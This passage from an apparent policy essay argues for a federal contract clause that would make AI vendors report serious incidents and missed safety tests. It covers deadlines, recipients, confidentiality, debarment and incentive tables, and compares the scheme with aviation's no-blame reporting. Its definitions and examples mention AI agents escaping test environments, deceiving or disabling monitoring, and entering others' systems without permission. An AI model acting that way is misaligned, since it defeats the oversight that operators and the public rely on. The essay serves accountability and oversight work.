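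The argument for a 72-hour deadline is that other organizations may be exposed to the same agent or weakness. Services Australia heard about its breach 83 days after it happened. More time would make reports more accurate, since more than half of the contractors that reported cyber incidents to the Pentagon didn't yet know whether the attack had succeeded. A short first report within 72 hours, a fuller one after 30 days and a final one at the end of the investigation would provide both early warning and accuracy. Daily updates, as in GSA's clause, would take engineers away from the repair. For a missed test, 30 days is enough, because nobody is in immediate danger and a lawyer may need to review the facts.

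### Recipients and confidentiality

Inspectors general are independent of the officials who chose the product, and they can subpoena records. They are good at finding out who knew about a problem and when, but less suited to judging engineering. Engineers may also write guarded reports if the reports go straight to criminal investigators.

A contracting officer can act on the contract but may have spent a year persuading the agency to adopt the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department formed in 2025 from the former AI Safety Institute, has staff who test advanced models, so it is the best of the three at understanding a report. But it has worked with developers largely through voluntary agreements, and companies might share less in joint testing if the same office handled evidence that could make them lose contracts.

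CAISI and the inspector general could divide the work. CAISI would receive reports of events, with a copy to the contracting officer, and the inspector general would receive reports of missed tests and any evidence that managers had concealed something. An inspector general would not need to understand how a model escaped to investigate why nobody reported it. CAISI could also maintain a single form that the states accept, since California can already recognize an equivalent federal requirement.

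Keeping incident reports confidential encourages candor, and it avoids publishing a description of how an agent left its test environment that could help someone else's agent do the same. But other developers need warning, and outsiders need to be able to check whether the government acts on what it learns. A sensible compromise is to keep the first report confidential, require the developer to tell any organization whose systems were affected, and publish an account once the developer has fixed the weakness. Removing the company's name from that account would do little to hide its identity, because there are so few large developers.

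An agency can promise confidentiality in a contract only as far as the law allows. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, but only Congress could add an exemption for AI incident reports like the one in California's law.

### The sanction

Debarment applies across all federal agencies, so companies that depend on federal sales fear it. But an agency that relies on a model may be reluctant to lose it, and there is no well-known case of an agency debarring a contractor solely for failing to disclose. A lesser penalty, such as a bar on new orders until the vendor files an overdue report, would be easier to impose and so more credible, though a large developer could treat the lost sales as minor.

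*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (Burr & Forman, 2026) recounts that all federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. This makes the threat of exclusion more credible, but it also gives vendors a reason to fear that officials could use an honest report against them in an unrelated dispute. A duty to disclose should therefore come with a written promise that the report alone will not count against the vendor.

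The most useful addition may be an annual statement, signed by a principal, that the vendor has filed every report it owes. A knowingly false statement could make later invoices false claims, and an engineer who knew the truth could sue for a share of the recovery. The 2023 proposal for a government-wide cyber clause included a similar statement about earlier incident reports. Contractors' serious objection is that the False Claims Act would turn disagreements about an untested definition into lawsuits with triple damages. Limiting the statement to what the signatory knows after a reasonable inquiry would partly address this. The requirement that a falsehood be material would do more, though it would also protect a vendor whose agency would have kept paying had it known the truth.

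### Sample wording

The following clause is illustrative and does not come from any bill or regulation.

> (a) *Events.* The Contractor must report an AI event to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a copy to the Contracting Officer, within 72 hours after an employee responsible for security, safety or monitoring reasonably believes the event occurred. The Contractor must send a fuller report within 30 days and a final report when its investigation ends.
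>
> (b) *Definition.* "AI event" means that (1) an AI system enters another party's computer system without permission; (2) an AI system disables or deceives the Contractor's monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke that behavior; (3) an AI system causes death, serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage, counting related events together; or (4) a person or AI system copies model weights without permission. Items (1) to (3) apply while the Contractor or an affiliate trains, tests or uses the system, or while an agency uses it.
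>
> (c) *Listed tests and safeguards.* If the Contractor finds that it did not carry out a test or safeguard listed in Attachment A, it must notify the agency Office of Inspector General and the Contracting Officer within 30 days.
>
> (d) *Effect of a report.* The Government will not treat a report, by itself, as evidence of fault or a reason for exclusion.
>
> (e) *Annual statement.* Each year a principal must state whether, to the principal's knowledge after reasonable inquiry, the Contractor has made every report this clause requires.
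>
> (f) *Failure to report.* A principal's knowing failure to make a required report is a cause for suspension or debarment.
>
> (g) *Suppliers.* The Contractor must include this clause in its agreement with the developer of any AI model it supplies under this contract. The developer must report directly to the Government.

Paragraph (f) would need a matching ground for debarment in Part 9 of the FAR. Without one, debarring officials could still act on a willful failure to perform a contract, or on any other cause serious enough to affect a company's present responsibility. An explicit ground would prevent disputes over whether a late report was serious enough.

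### When disclosure pays

A company that considers only money will disclose an incident when disclosure costs less than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss it would suffer if the government discovered its silence. The invented numbers below illustrate which parts of the clause matter.

Suppose Tarnfield, the hypothetical developer, is testing an agent that breaks into a hospital supplier's servers. Disclosure would cost Tarnfield $6 million in lost sales, legal fees and compensation. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it loses the same $6 million plus $4 million because customers no longer trust it. Its managers put the chance of discovery at 20 percent. The expected cost of silence is then $2 million, so the managers have a financial reason to say nothing.

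Debarment would also cost Tarnfield $50 million in profit from federal sales. If it were certain to follow discovery, the total loss would be $60 million and the expected cost of silence $12 million, so disclosure would be cheaper. But the managers may doubt that agencies would give up a model they use every day. If the managers put the chance of debarment after discovery at one in ten, it adds only $5 million to the expected loss, and the expected cost of silence falls to $3 million.

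| Tarnfield's situation | Chance of discovery | Chance of debarment after discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debarment | 20% | 0% | $2 million | $6 million | Silence |
| Certain debarment | 20% | 100% | $12 million | $6 million | Disclosure |
| Doubtful debarment | 20% | 10% | $3 million | $6 million | Silence |
| Doubtful debarment, with whistleblowers | 50% | 10% | $7.5 million | $6 million | Disclosure |
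| Doubtful debarment, with leniency | 20% | 10% | $3 million | $4 million | Silence |
| Doubtful debarment, with leniency and a few whistleblowers | 30% | 10% | $4.5 million | $4 million | Disclosure |

With a 20 percent chance of discovery, disclosure becomes the cheaper choice only if the managers believe debarment is at least 40 percent likely. Rewards for whistleblowers can make disclosure the cheaper choice without a change in the penalty, because they encourage engineers who saw the logs to report, which makes discovery more likely. Leniency, such as a promise not to cancel orders over a reported accident, lowers the cost of disclosure. It is not enough alone in this example, but it reduces how much the chance of discovery must rise.

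Debarment has little effect on the largest developers. A company preparing to go public might expect to lose $500 million if it disclosed an incident and $700 million if it stayed silent and was discovered. It would disclose only if it thought discovery was at least 71 percent likely. If discovery also led to certain debarment, costing another $50 million, that threshold would fall to 67 percent. Independent testing, access to logs and protections for employees would probably do more to encourage this company to disclose than a harsher penalty.

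Missed tests are the hardest failures to get vendors to disclose. If a skipped test harmed nobody, managers might put the chance of discovery at 5 percent. If discovery would cost the company $15 million, the expected loss from staying silent is $750,000, which is less than the $1 million that disclosure would cost in awkward meetings and delayed sales. The annual statement matters most in these cases because it puts the person who signs it at personal risk.

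Managers are not this calculating, and many would report because the law required it or because they thought it right. They may also be more reluctant to report than the figures imply, since the manager who approved the weak test environment may lose their job over a disclosure that costs the company little.

### No-blame reporting in aviation

The main alternative to a duty backed by penalties is a promise that nobody will suffer for reporting. Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

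The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System and in 1976 gave NASA the job of running it, because pilots did not trust their regulator with their mistakes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, which NASA's analysts add to a public database after removing the names. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was not deliberate and the person has a clean recent record.

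NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected about two million reports, mostly about errors that harmed nobody, such as a wrong altitude or a misheard instruction. A rule enforced by penalties probably would not produce as much information about near misses. But NASA warns users that the reports are voluntary and unverified, and that they should not use them to calculate how often a problem occurs. The FAA's immunity also does not cover the deliberate conduct that a disclosure duty is meant to expose.

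Federal contractors have volunteered thousands of reports of cyber activity but very few reports of their own fraud. An AI accident falls between these two cases because the developer is responsible for the agent but usually didn't intend the harm.

The aviation bargain would also give AI staff less reason to report. Pilots value immunity from the FAA because the agency can suspend their licenses. AI engineers have no such license and mainly fear retaliation by their employers, which a government promise of immunity would not prevent. A report about an unusual escape at one of a handful of laboratories would be easy to trace, even without names.

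Compulsory reports are better for measuring how often something goes wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared press-based records of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing such cars on public roads. The press-based records contained 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. Incidents entered the records an average of 170 days after they happened, and 57 percent of the months had none. The paper concluded that statistical models built on such data were inadequate for judging risk without expert judgment. California's compulsory reports, combined with its figures for miles driven, provided a reliable rate to check against.

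Aviation uses both methods. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, while the NASA system collects smaller errors. The same division would suit AI. The protected reporting program in the House defense bill could collect near misses and weaknesses, and the contract clause could cover the four defined events. Without the clause, a developer could leave its worst accident out of its reports and still appear cooperative.

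### Over-reporting, weaker frameworks and market exit

Contractors sent inspectors general a large number of disclosures about padded time cards after 2008, and a disclosure duty for AI vendors might have a similar result. OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organizations about its models' behavior in 2026. If each notice had required a separate federal report, CAISI would have had a lot to read, but far less than the Pentagon's inspector general does. Developers could also combine related events in one report.

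A more serious problem is that officials might misread the numbers. Abraham and colleagues warn that a count of incidents combines how often harm happens, how widely people use the systems and how readily people report it. Suppose a developer reports 20 events in a year when its agents ran for one million hours. The next year, it reports 30 events over three million hours. The count rose by half, but the rate fell from 20 to 10 per million hours. Reports should therefore include the hours that agents ran, as California collects the miles that self-driving cars travel.

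The objection about frameworks is stronger. If breaking a commitment leads to a federal report, lawyers will advise companies to make fewer commitments and word them loosely. A disclosure duty would add to the incentive developers already have in California and New York, where breaking a published framework can bring a fine. Attaching a list of tests to the contract solves the problem for those tests, because the company can't remove them on its own. But the rest of the framework could still become vaguer, and the list could be out of date within a year. An agency could require the vendor to propose an update with each major model, though the vendor would then be negotiating its own obligations with a customer that wants the new model quickly.

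Vendors may also decide that federal business is not worth the trouble. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned about companies leaving in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Its warnings deserve some weight because its members make a significant percentage of the sales under GSA's contracts. Mondaq describes the June draft's possible conflict with ordinary commercial terms as a major industry concern, and the final clause did not settle it.

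The largest developers seem unlikely to leave the federal market over a reporting duty. They sold their products to agencies for a dollar or less in 2025, which suggests they value federal customers for more than the immediate revenue. State law also already requires them to watch for serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues summarize an argument that developers can comply with different AI rules in each market at little expense, because they can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. An incident report is paperwork of this kind, although its effects on the developer's reputation would extend beyond one market.

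The burden would be heavier for a small company, or for a developer that publishes its weights and does not know who uses them. The 10²⁶ threshold exempts most small companies. Paragraph (g) would stop a reseller from supplying an open model unless its developer had signed the clause, which would in practice bar many open models from federal sales. An exception should let the reseller report instead, covering events in its own use of the model and in the agencies' use.

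### A regulation or a statute

The FAR Council could write the clause without waiting for Congress. The councils added the debarment ground on their own authority in 2008, and it has lasted 18 years, so part of a disclosure rule can survive without a statute requiring it.

The present council has less discretion, because Executive Order 14275 now requires any provision without a statutory basis to be essential. Under the council's interim rewrite of Part 1, such provisions expire after four years unless the council renews them. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) reports that, under the September proposals, an agency would generally need a deviation to use a clause in a commercial purchase if the FAR does not prescribe it for such purchases. Most AI models are commercial products, so a disclosure clause would miss most of the market unless the council prescribed it for commercial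 purchases.

Supporters could argue that the duty is essential because OpenAI's agents used government websites in unintended ways, and an agency can't judge whether a supplier is responsible if only the supplier knows about its accidents. Reporting duties have also survived recent cuts. When the Department of War (2026) suspended its plan for outside cybersecurity certification in July, it kept the clause with the 72-hour reporting duty as its baseline.

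The duty's company-wide reach is the part most open to legal challenge. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court found that the president had probably exceeded his purchasing authority by requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The court thought that a general power to make federal buying economical and efficient did not extend to a public health measure. Another appeals court upheld the requirement the next year, but vacated its decision after the mandate had ended. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to report accidents in tests unrelated to any federal order. The government would answer that it is asking only for information about a supplier's reliability, which is much closer to ordinary purchasing than a medical requirement is. That answer is weaker for research models the agency will never buy than for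 models it uses.

An individual agency can move faster. GSA put its AI clause into effect through a class deviation and could add the four events the same way for its own contracts. A later administrator could remove them just as quickly, and the clause still wouldn't cover contracts the Pentagon awards directly.

Congress could settle most of these problems with one statute that covers commercial purchases and other transaction agreements, exempts the reports from public records requests, protects engineers from retaliation and requires CAISI to read the reports. But legislators might write a narrow definition, as California did, and also override the state laws, which would leave the government with less information than before. Technical definitions in a statute are also slow to change.

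The 2008 Act avoided that last difficulty by being short and leaving the details to the councils. An illustrative equivalent for AI might read: "Not later than 180 days after enactment, the Federal Acquisition Regulation shall require developers of covered AI models supplied to the Government, including as commercial products, to give timely notice of serious AI safety incidents and of failures to carry out tests or safeguards required by contract." The defense bill is a natural place for it because section 1501 already creates a program to receive such reports but does not specify whether vendors must send any.
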